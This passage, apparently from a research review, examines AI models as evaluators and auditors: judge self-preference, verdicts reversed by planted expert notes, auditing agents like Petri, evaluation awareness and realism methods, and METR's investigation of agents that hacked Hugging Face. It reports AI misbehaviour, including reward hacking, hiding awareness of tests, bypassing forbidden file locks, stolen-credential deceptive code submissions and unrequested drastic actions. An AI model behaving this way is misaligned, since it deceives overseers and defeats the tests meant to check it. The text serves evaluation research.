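| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little bias either way. LongCat was both the best at spotting clearly better answers and the most biased towards its own answers. A judge can have both traits because the ability test uses pairs with an obvious winner, while the bias appears in pairs without one.

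More capable models still show the bias, but Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the better models, was the most biased against itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports from this study that stronger models often have a stronger bias, which goes further than the data support.

The method also has trouble separating self-preference from a preference for certain styles. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers, although Yang and colleagues say that the baseline removes general style preferences. The baseline averages over many pairs of other models' answers, where a preference for bullet points helps some answers and hurts others, so it mostly captures how often the judge keeps the same verdict when the answers swap places.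 The definition of equal quality is also rough, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal.

Other studies disagree about how much of this self-preference is real. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that when a judge can't solve a question, it often picks its own wrong answer but might have picked another model's just as readily. After they corrected for this, only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. However, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found the bias even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer follows a formatting instruction. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if the answer was their own.

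### Do evaluators favour their own developer's models?

Some evaluators are stricter with all models, so an evaluator's scores for its own developer's models aren't enough to show whether it favours them. In *SkillForgeBench*, the agent judge running on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 far less often than the judge running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Sonnet may still have been more lenient with Opus than with other companies' models.

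*GAUGE* (2026) compares how Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored customer-service agents on a seven-point scale. Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points larger than for other agents. This result doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents or GPT-5.5 was unusually harsh on them. The two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific requests, one judge's bias toward its own runs was large enough to affect the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges, but it scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other judges' scores implied, about twice the gap between first and second place. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

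Some studies find little or no bias among judges towards models from their own providers. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which simulates AI agents committing crimes, found no sign of it in its four judges. In the translation tests of *M-GATE* (2026), the bias was small and came mostly from Google's judge.

Anthropic tested this kind of leniency in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models graded the safety of transcripts that the same small Claude model had written, but were told that either Claude or another company's model had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1. *The Quiet Bundling* similarly found that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not give meaningfully higher grades to code labelled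 as their own company's.

Both of those experiments test the effect of a name. *K-Bench* hid the names and still found self-preference, so writing style may matter more, at least for some judges. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide the style as well. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing the whole answer could bring it back. They take this as evidence that judges respond to deeper features of an answer as well as its wording. Blinding doesn't make a judge neutral, but it is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

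Using judges from several model families reduces the effect of any one bias. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 models grade one another's conversations about images, and all 11 favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. In a panel of all 11, this self-preference adds only about 0.24 points to a model's own average. A panel of three reduces the effect much less. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.83-point preference for itself would still add about 0.28 points to its average, two-thirds of the gap between first and second place. *K-Bench* therefore recommends keeping contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outnumber them.

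Yang and colleagues instead changed the judge's instructions. Each judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% across four biased models, but much of that came from LongCat, which fell by 70%. The other three fell by less than 20% on average.

### How one bad check becomes a confident verdict

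An agent judge can make a mistake early and then build on it. Suppose a research agent writes a report recommending a drug for an 80-year-old patient. The report says the drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30% and cites a trial, but the trial excluded everyone over 75.

1. The judge decides to check whether the trial found a 30% reduction. The more important question is whether the result applies to someone aged 80.
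2. It searches the web and finds a press release that gives the 30% figure but doesn't mention the age limit.
3. It saves a note: "Stroke claim verified."
4. When it reaches the recommendation, it relies on the note and doesn't open the trial.
5. It approves the report with "high confidence" and lists a dozen sources.

The verdict is wrong because the agent missed the age limit, even though every source is real and the figure is correct. A single LLM judge could also have missed the limit, but it couldn't have supported its verdict with a dozen sources. You et al. warn that an agent's memory can preserve mistakes across steps or even cases, and that a verdict may look well supported when the process behind it has failed.

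Agent evaluators can misjudge whether they have enough evidence. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), an agent collects evidence about biomedical claims until a judge decides there is enough. A judge trained for this task agreed with the reference answers on 80% of 101 claims, while two general-purpose models used as judges agreed on 65% and 67%. The general-purpose models rated the evidence as more complete and stopped the search after about 2.5 rounds of judging, compared with 3.2 for the trained judge.

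An earlier conclusion can also outweigh evidence the judge has just collected. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) gave four tool-using judges a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed an agent's work. The note always contradicted the judge's usual verdict. It reversed up to 40% of previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent because the note said the work was incomplete.

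The researchers used three models to classify these reversals. For the two Claude judges, about 67% and 75% of the reversals were like the database case, where the judge investigated normally, reached the right conclusion and then followed the note. The two open models more often stopped searching early or made up evidence. The Claude judges also changed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations. This doesn't show that investigating longer caused the errors, because difficult cases probably take longer and are easier to get wrong.

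In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that an error was present influenced the judge much more than one asking it to check for the error. Confident wording and attributing the note to an expert also increased the effect. Of the named sources, an earlier AI judge had the least influence, but the effect was still substantial, which is a concern for pipelines that pass one model's verdict to the next.

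Some deference is sensible, since real experts are often right. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts but also fixed 30% of its wrong ones. Brown and colleagues added a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, which reduced these figures to 5% and 12%. If the judge is normally right in 80 of 100 cases, the note spoils about 14 verdicts and fixes 6 without the warning, compared with 4 and about 2 with it. The warning is clearly worthwhile when notes are this unreliable, but it could do harm when they are usually right.

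### Why a long evidence trail can mislead

Brown and colleagues also required the judge to cite specific evidence for each criterion. This only slightly reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned, from 18% to 16%. A judge can cite the evidence it looked at and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

They also don't show what the judge failed to check. A reviewer of the drug report could open all 12 sources, confirm the 30% figure and still not think about the age limit. A quick review may also miss a mistake that is in the record. If one of 40 steps is wrong, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 12.5% chance of seeing it. People who supervise AI judgments also tend to defer to them, according to Tech Times.

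Before reading the judge's explanation, reviewers can protect themselves by deciding what evidence would settle the question. For the drug report, they would probably ask who took part in the trial. They can then check the record for that evidence and treat its absence as a warning.

Human spot checks should also include cases the evaluator passed. In the assessment of Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged most strongly and found one possible case and several other kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating. One flag arose only because the grader had seen just part of a long transcript. The review corrected the grader's false alarms but couldn't reveal problems it had missed in the other 980 transcripts. If 20 of those contained a problem,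 checking 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

### What an audit finds depends on the auditor

Petri's results, like Bloom's, depend on which model runs the audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in this case coding agents using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each ran 20 audits of Grok 4.5 and 20 of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Three models from other developers scored the transcripts from 1 to 10.

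The two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 with Grok as the auditor, but both scored near the bottom of the scale with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who used only GPT-5.6 Sol could have concluded that neither target had much of a problem. Grok also elicited far more reward hacking from its own model than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This is some evidence that Grok was not lenient toward its own model, but two auditors are too few to be sure.

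The material given to the auditor also affected the scores. When Grok could use a real codebase as inspiration for its scenarios, the averages fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Giving auditors records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the scores for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But the auditors seem to have learned little from the records, since most of the increase also appeared when they read only the benchmark's abstract. The researchers found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

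An earlier study from Anthropic's fellows programme found that real codebases did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. When Slater and colleagues repeated their own test with that study's materials and scenario, scores still fell in three of four pairs. The effect may depend on the models involved.

Refusals and safeguards can also prevent models from completing evaluations. OpenAI's safeguards flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits of harmful compliance as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them, so Slater and colleagues dropped that auditor from the analysis. They had already replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused too often.

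The length of an audit can also change its result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to test whether filtering a model's training data would make its behaviour less concerning. One filter appeared to help when audits could last 30 turns. The benefit disappeared at 10 turns, where the model trained on filtered data scored 0.31 points worse than the original model and the one trained on unfiltered data scored 0.26 points worse. The comparison is less certain because the shorter test covered the filters unevenly.

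Short audits may also help explain Petri's poor result on AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues limited its conversations to 15 turns, half the current default. For each target, the investigator then saw only the 50 transcripts, out of about 318, that Petri's judge selected as most concerning or bizarre, so it could have missed subtle behaviour that appeared only in the others.

The choice of judge can change the result even when the transcripts are the same. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the most lenient judge's average score was 0.32 higher than the strictest judge's on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.30 difference between the best and worst models being graded. Slater and colleagues used three judges, which agreed moderately about behaviour, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75.

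*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) separates the judge's effect from that of the model that writes the scenarios. It uses Bloom on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after altering the model's word probabilities to make it encourage self-harm. The table shows how often the judge found this behaviour.

| | Gemma 4 judges | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 writes the scenarios | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the scenarios | 97.7% | 89.6% |

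All four results show that the method works, and *BLOOM-WILT* calls them stable. But they differ by up to 10 points, even though the researchers had pushed the behaviour close to its maximum. Evaluators could disagree more about less obvious behaviour.

Using several auditors and judges makes it easier to see which findings depend on the evaluator. Anthropic's second version of Petri used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends using at least two different models and checking against human experts. If one auditor repeatedly elicits reward hacking and another finds none, a human should read the first auditor's transcripts.

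### Text that sways the evaluator

The material under review can contain text, deliberate or accidental, that influences the verdict. A program might include a comment that a senior engineer has approved it, or a web page might contain instructions that an agent follows by mistake. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a false note in the middle of the transcript changed verdicts, though it had about half as much effect as one in the judge's instructions.

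Agent judges are more vulnerable than single LLM judges because they read more material and can act on it. An agent with broad permissions might delete a file or send private data to a website. You et al. recommend limiting the agent's tools, setting clear rules for when it must stop, and passing unresolved cases to people. For example, a judge could inspect a copy of the finished work without access to the original or the internet.

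These restrictions limit the damage, but the text can still sway the verdict. They can also block the evidence that makes an agent useful, since a judge without internet access can't check a cited trial. A separate model that sees only the tool results and the rubric, not the target's comments, could provide some protection, although tool results can also contain misleading text.

### Models that learn to satisfy the judge

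A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts train another model. Suppose a judge evaluates 95% of ordinary answers correctly but always accepts a certain kind of false explanation. If that explanation appears in one answer in 100, it lowers the judge's accuracy by only one percentage point. But training rewards the explanation every time, so the model may learn to use it in most of its answers. The 95% figure would then be a poor estimate of the judge's accuracy on the trained model's answers.

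*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an attempt to correct such weaknesses in a system where agents improve themselves. Over six rounds of changes to the judge, rewriting the content of its rubric did not help. The only change that helped was a rule about the order in which the judge had to write its output. The paper recommends rejecting any change that fails a fixed check, such as an automated test, even if the judge approves it. Such checks are harder to manipulate, but a model can still exploit a badly written test.

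Adding more judges may not help when they share a doubt. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a model trained on such judges' verdicts learned to refuse, even when the verdicts came from a jury of several judges.

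## Whether models behave normally when an agent tests them

A single LLM judge may misinterpret records of real use, but the behaviour in those records did happen. An auditing agent invents the employer, the user and the files, so the target model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the target behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will make it look safer than it is.

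Suspicion can also make a target look worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, the belief that the websites or tools in a scenario are fake. A model that believes this may take harmful actions because it thinks they can't hurt anyone. In 89% of runs of simulated cybersecurity scenarios that AISI ran with Petri, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other six models. Astra was right that the results were fabricated, so its behaviour in these scenarios may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

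### What gives a test away

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the task itself. To find out whether a coding agent will resist replacement, an auditor has to threaten to replace it, which few real users do. Other clues come from a clumsy simulation, such as a folder whose contents change between two listings, or a tool that does exactly what a saboteur would need. A more careful auditor can keep the folder consistent, but it still has to make the threat to run the test.

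Souly and colleagues measured whether models could recognize a simulation when the task itself was ordinary. They had an auditor re-create coding tasks from AISI staff's use of Claude Code, using an improved version of Petri that imitated Claude Code's tools and system prompt. They showed models a real transcript next to a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the same models could recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high.

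Clues from the task that suggest a test make an audit less misleading if the real situation would make the model equally suspicious. For example, a model that suspects a test whenever someone threatens to replace it will also suspect one when the threat is real, so the audit may still predict how it would behave then.

### Petri 2.0's two remedies

In the second version of Petri, Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable clues. It added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. The new seeds gave the auditor more background, so that it had less to invent, and left out phrases saying that nobody was watching. They also moved opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and made them less obvious.

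Anthropic tested the remedies on 10 targets. On the Claude models, the median relative drop in stated evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds alone, 37.2% with the classifier alone and 47.3% with both. The combined drop is close to the roughly 51% expected if the two remedies worked independently, so they seem to remove mostly different clues. Even with both, at the median drop, a target that had mentioned a test in 30 of 100 conversations would still mention one in about 16.

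As a side effect of the remedies, several targets took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, especially when Anthropic used both remedies. In the transcripts, some targets appeared to miss or ignore the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and in the middle of routine material. In the confectionery example, a target that never opens the memo about sugar can't overreact to it, so its lower score wouldn't be evidence of restraint. Scoring only the runs in which the target read the memo would help to separate restraint from missed opportunities.

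Anthropic also revised the seeds by looking for statements about testing in the target models' reasoning. It expected the changes to also make the models less likely to recognize a test without saying so, but had no firm evidence of how much.

### Realism win rate

Counting such statements misses a target that notices the test and doesn't mention it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a different measure. They gave an LLM judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. They repeated this with every real transcript in their set:

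realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic / all pairs

If the judge picks the audit in 5 of 25 pairs, the win rate is 20%. A judge that can't tell the difference scores about 50%, and a rate near zero means the judge almost always spots the audit.

The test used five scenarios in which a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and one of those tests is impossible to pass. With standard Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. With the library, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged audits as looking too clean much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because real codebases are harder for an auditor to keep track of.

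The target, also Sonnet 4.5, cheated at about the same rate in the more realistic audits. This suggests that the crude simulation had not been affecting how often Sonnet cheated in these five scenarios. It doesn't show that evaluation awareness is harmless, because the judge could still identify the improved audits in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is being tested or in real use. With 50 audits in each condition, a change of ten percentage points could also go unnoticed. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the margin of error was large. Slater's tests with other models mostly found the opposite.

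Real materials helped much less when the task itself revealed that it was a test. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%.

The measure is also biased. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, the judge tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests. A low win rate can therefore mean that a scenario is unusual rather than badly simulated. This result also supports the idea that some suspicion carries over into real use, although Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in only about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests.

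### Dish and other attempts at realism

Dish, an add-on that Anthropic announced with Petri 3.0, goes further than giving the auditor real materials to copy by running the target inside Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. Each supplies its own system prompt, tools and automatic reminders. The auditor still plays the user and makes up tool results, so it can contradict itself.

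Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes the add-on, Dish, as a collaboration with AISI's red team. Dish's design draws on Souly and colleagues' improved version of Petri, but their published tests did not use Dish.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues measured Dish in September 2026 alongside a second technique, critique refinement. In critique refinement, a separate copy of the target model criticises anything that looks like a test in the auditor's draft message before it is sent. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, four drafts went through two rounds of this on every turn. The table shows realism win rates, as judged by the target model itself.

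| Target | Coding scenarios, standard Petri | Coding scenarios, Dish | Wider set, standard Petri | Wider set, critique refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Dish's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and stated awareness stayed roughly the same. Critique refinement reduced stated awareness, and combining the two techniques gave the highest win rates in the coding scenarios. But the stronger targets still recognised nearly all the audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated Souly's test with ordinary coding tasks, and neither technique alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20%. The newer models could evidently detect a simulation even when nothing about the task was suspicious.

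More realistic audits raised scores for concerning behaviour for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them for GPT-5.5. The realistic audits were subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, where it had refused the blunt version. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, in response to blatant wrongdoing that the realistic audits no longer contained. Removing clues that a model is being tested can therefore change the test itself. GPT-5.5's audits also strayed furthest from their seed instructions.

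Realism also trades off against finding problems. When the researchers used a similar budget for longer audits with many branches, the worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audits but looked much less realistic. Another weakness of critique refinement is that a copy of the target helps design the target's own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of collusion, but they did not investigate it closely.

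An auditor can also continue a real session instead of building a scenario from scratch. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them towards a chosen situation, such as a locked file that the target needs to edit. A judge gave these audits a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits built from scratch. In 900 audits, no target stated that it was in a test, and only five responses raised the possibility.

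The method still elicited misbehaviour. One target, Kimi K3, kept bypassing file locks after a written project rule forbade it. But the auditor added at most three exchanges to each session, so much of what the judge read was genuine. The method also works best for situations that could plausibly arise from ordinary coding sessions, which excludes many of the high-stakes scenarios that auditors care about. The 0.29 for audits built from scratch is far above most of the rates in the table, probably because the studies used different judges and transcripts. Win rates from different studies therefore aren't comparable.

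### Does less talk of testing mean less awareness?

Developers often report how frequently a model mentions being tested, but AISI's tests of two Claude models suggest that this rate can fall even as models recognise more tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

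Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap for Mythos 5, which said it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs without being asked, but identified one in 45% when asked. In Ahlqvist's experiments, GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned a test but picked out the standard audits in about 99% of comparisons.

Defenders of the stated rate can reply that asking a model about testing prompts it to consider the possibility. A model that recognises a test when asked may not have considered it while working. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the stated rate as a lower limit on awareness and the ability to recognise a test as closer to an upper limit. On that reading, the true rate of awareness for Mythos 5 could be almost anywhere between 2% and 45%. Anthropic found a significantly higher stated rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, so the rate is not falling everywhere.

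Researchers have tried to detect whether a model recognises a test by reading its internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, while removing any mention of testing from its reasoning. The sign shows which answers involved recognition, so detectors can be checked against it. They tried three families of detectors, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They consider this an easy case, because the model relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

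It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about testing had little effect on open models' benchmark answers. In another study, such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and in a third they reduced covert misbehaviour. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of the work on Dish and critique refinement, reports that lower awareness is associated with more misbehaviour in Claude models but less misbehaviour in some other models.

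Good results are hard to interpret when models might not behave normally during a test. In AISI's cybersecurity scenarios, Anthropic's newer models took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising tests.

### Should evaluators use real conversations instead?

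The alternative is to have a single judge score what models do in real conversations. Reading them after release means that any harm has already happened, but a developer can replay old conversations with a new model first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations and cut each one after a message from the user.
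2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
3. A single judge checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. After release, the same judge checked real conversations with the new model, to see whether the forecast was right.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled replays as tests far less often than it did standard evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

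When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays had predicted the direction 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, replays were right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. Their worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

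The main weakness of replaying old conversations is that it can miss rare events, as any random sample can. A replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with capabilities that earlier models lacked, whereas an auditing agent can invent situations that involve them.

Another problem is that only developers have access to the conversations. Williams and colleagues also replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

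Agent tasks are harder to replay than chats because a new model may call tools that the old one never used. Researchers had a language model simulate the missing tool results. A judge mistook the simulated results for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons at first, and in 49.5% once the simulator had access to the original transcript, a copy of the codebase, past tool results and read-only network services. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

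Replays scored by a single judge are the better guide to common misbehaviour in ordinary use, because researchers have checked forecasts from these replays against what happened after release. Neither method has been checked this way for rare, high-stakes behaviour.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To learn whether models that don't mention a test have failed to recognise it, researchers need a detector that works on models like Donnelly's, where they know the answer. They could then apply it to successive releases. If models mentioned tests less often but the detector found recognition just as often, the drop in mentions would not be reassuring. Researchers would also need to change a target's belief about whether it is being tested without changing the scenario, for example by adjusting its internal activity, and see whether it misbehaved more. Donnelly and colleagues cite earlier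 work in which such adjustments changed behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, from one model to another.

Choosing between audits and real conversations requires comparing their forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared replays to difficult prompts, but not to agent-run audits. Audits don't estimate how often a situation arises, so a fair comparison should use matching situations. A developer could search its logs for sessions in which a coding agent met a locked file, then compare how often the agent bypassed the lock in those sessions and in audits. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% would take about 200 real sessions and 200 audits.

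Some behaviours are too rare to appear in the logs. Researchers could plant one in a model, give one team replayed conversations and another team an auditing agent with the same budget, and see which team finds it.

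## Cost, scale and false alarms

Calling an AI evaluator "scalable" can mean that it costs less than human evaluators, that it costs less than a single LLM judge, or that it stays accurate across a huge number of cases. Agent judges cost much less than human evaluators but usually more than a single LLM judge. High volume is a problem for both agent judges and single LLM judges, because even a small error rate then produces thousands of false alarms.

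### What an agent's verdict costs

Zhuge and colleagues report that, on DevAI, their agent judge took 97.72% less time and cost 97.64% less than human evaluation. The human experts spent 86.5 hours in total, so the agent needed just under two. On average, running one coding agent on all 55 tasks took 14 hours and cost about $211, so judging added little to the time needed for a full test.

Comparing the agent with the 86.5 hours of human grading overstates the time it saved, because that total covers three experts and their debates. The agent judge was about as accurate as one careful expert, and each expert spent about 19 hours grading alone. Compared with one expert, the agent saved about 90% of the time. Neither figure includes the time needed to write DevAI's 365 requirements, which both human and model judges need.

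Both percentages compare the agent with people. Zhuge and colleagues also say their method is as cost-effective as a single judge, but agents normally use far more tokens than a single judge does. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around an agent usually resends everything at each step, including the results of earlier checks.

*GPT-5.6 The System Card* gives launch prices for GPT-5.6 Sol of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a single judge that reads a 50,000-token transcript once and writes 1,000 tokens costs $0.28. An agent judge that takes 20 steps with the transcript in its context, writing 1,000 tokens at each step, reads a million tokens and costs $5.60, or 20 times as much. Tool results would raise the agent's cost, and discounts for repeated input would lower it.

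Good design can narrow this gap. Sanayei and colleagues' agent, SAURON, searched the recording instead of keeping all of it in context, which cut its cost by about two-thirds. TIR-Judge learned to make few tool calls.

An auditing agent costs even more because it has to produce the transcript that will be judged. In a 30-turn audit where the auditor and the target each write 1,000 tokens per turn, the transcript is 60,000 tokens long. Each side rereads the growing conversation on every turn, which adds up to roughly 900,000 input tokens each. If both run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the conversation costs about $11 without discounts, and a single judge can then score it for about $0.33. The fair comparison for the $11 is the cost of having a researcher write the scenario and play every part in it.

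### An investigation too large for people

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR needed agents to analyse them because people could not have finished the job alone.

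If those transcripts averaged five million tokens, a person reading at an ordinary 20,000 or so tokens an hour would need 325,000 hours, or about 160 working years. GPT-5.6 Sol could read them all once for about $32,500 at its launch price. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in free credits, so much of that probably went to asking many questions about the same material and to work on the agents' 70,000 messages and files.

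OpenAI raised METR's limit on model use from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. METR normally ran below these limits. At Sol's launch price for input, 400 million tokens a minute would have used up $400,000 in under three and a half hours.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on Sol, which often managed teams of further agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of reports. METR describes several kinds of failure:

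- One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The agents' reports were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings.
- Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The last problem involved an agent under review that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case. It made the summary worse by suggesting that the first agent had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the hackers' message board had approved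 the change.

METR also could not rule out that Sol had misled it on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own conduct. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one.

The investigators tried to check the agents' work by hand, but short transcript excerpts made little sense without pages of context. Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents were about as capable as the ones they were investigating, but that was not enough. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the record and had trouble getting useful analysis out of the agents it delegated to. The investigators understood some central parts of the story only on their last visit, after OpenAI had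 given them a more complete set of transcripts.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the investigation in the time available. The report does not measure the agents' error rate, so it does not show how unreliable their work was.

### How many known cases do AI auditors catch?

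To measure an evaluator's error rate, researchers need transcripts that people have already labelled. In October 2025, METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of such transcripts from leading models working on METR's own test tasks. METR also measured how well AI models could find the misbehaviour its reviewers had labelled.

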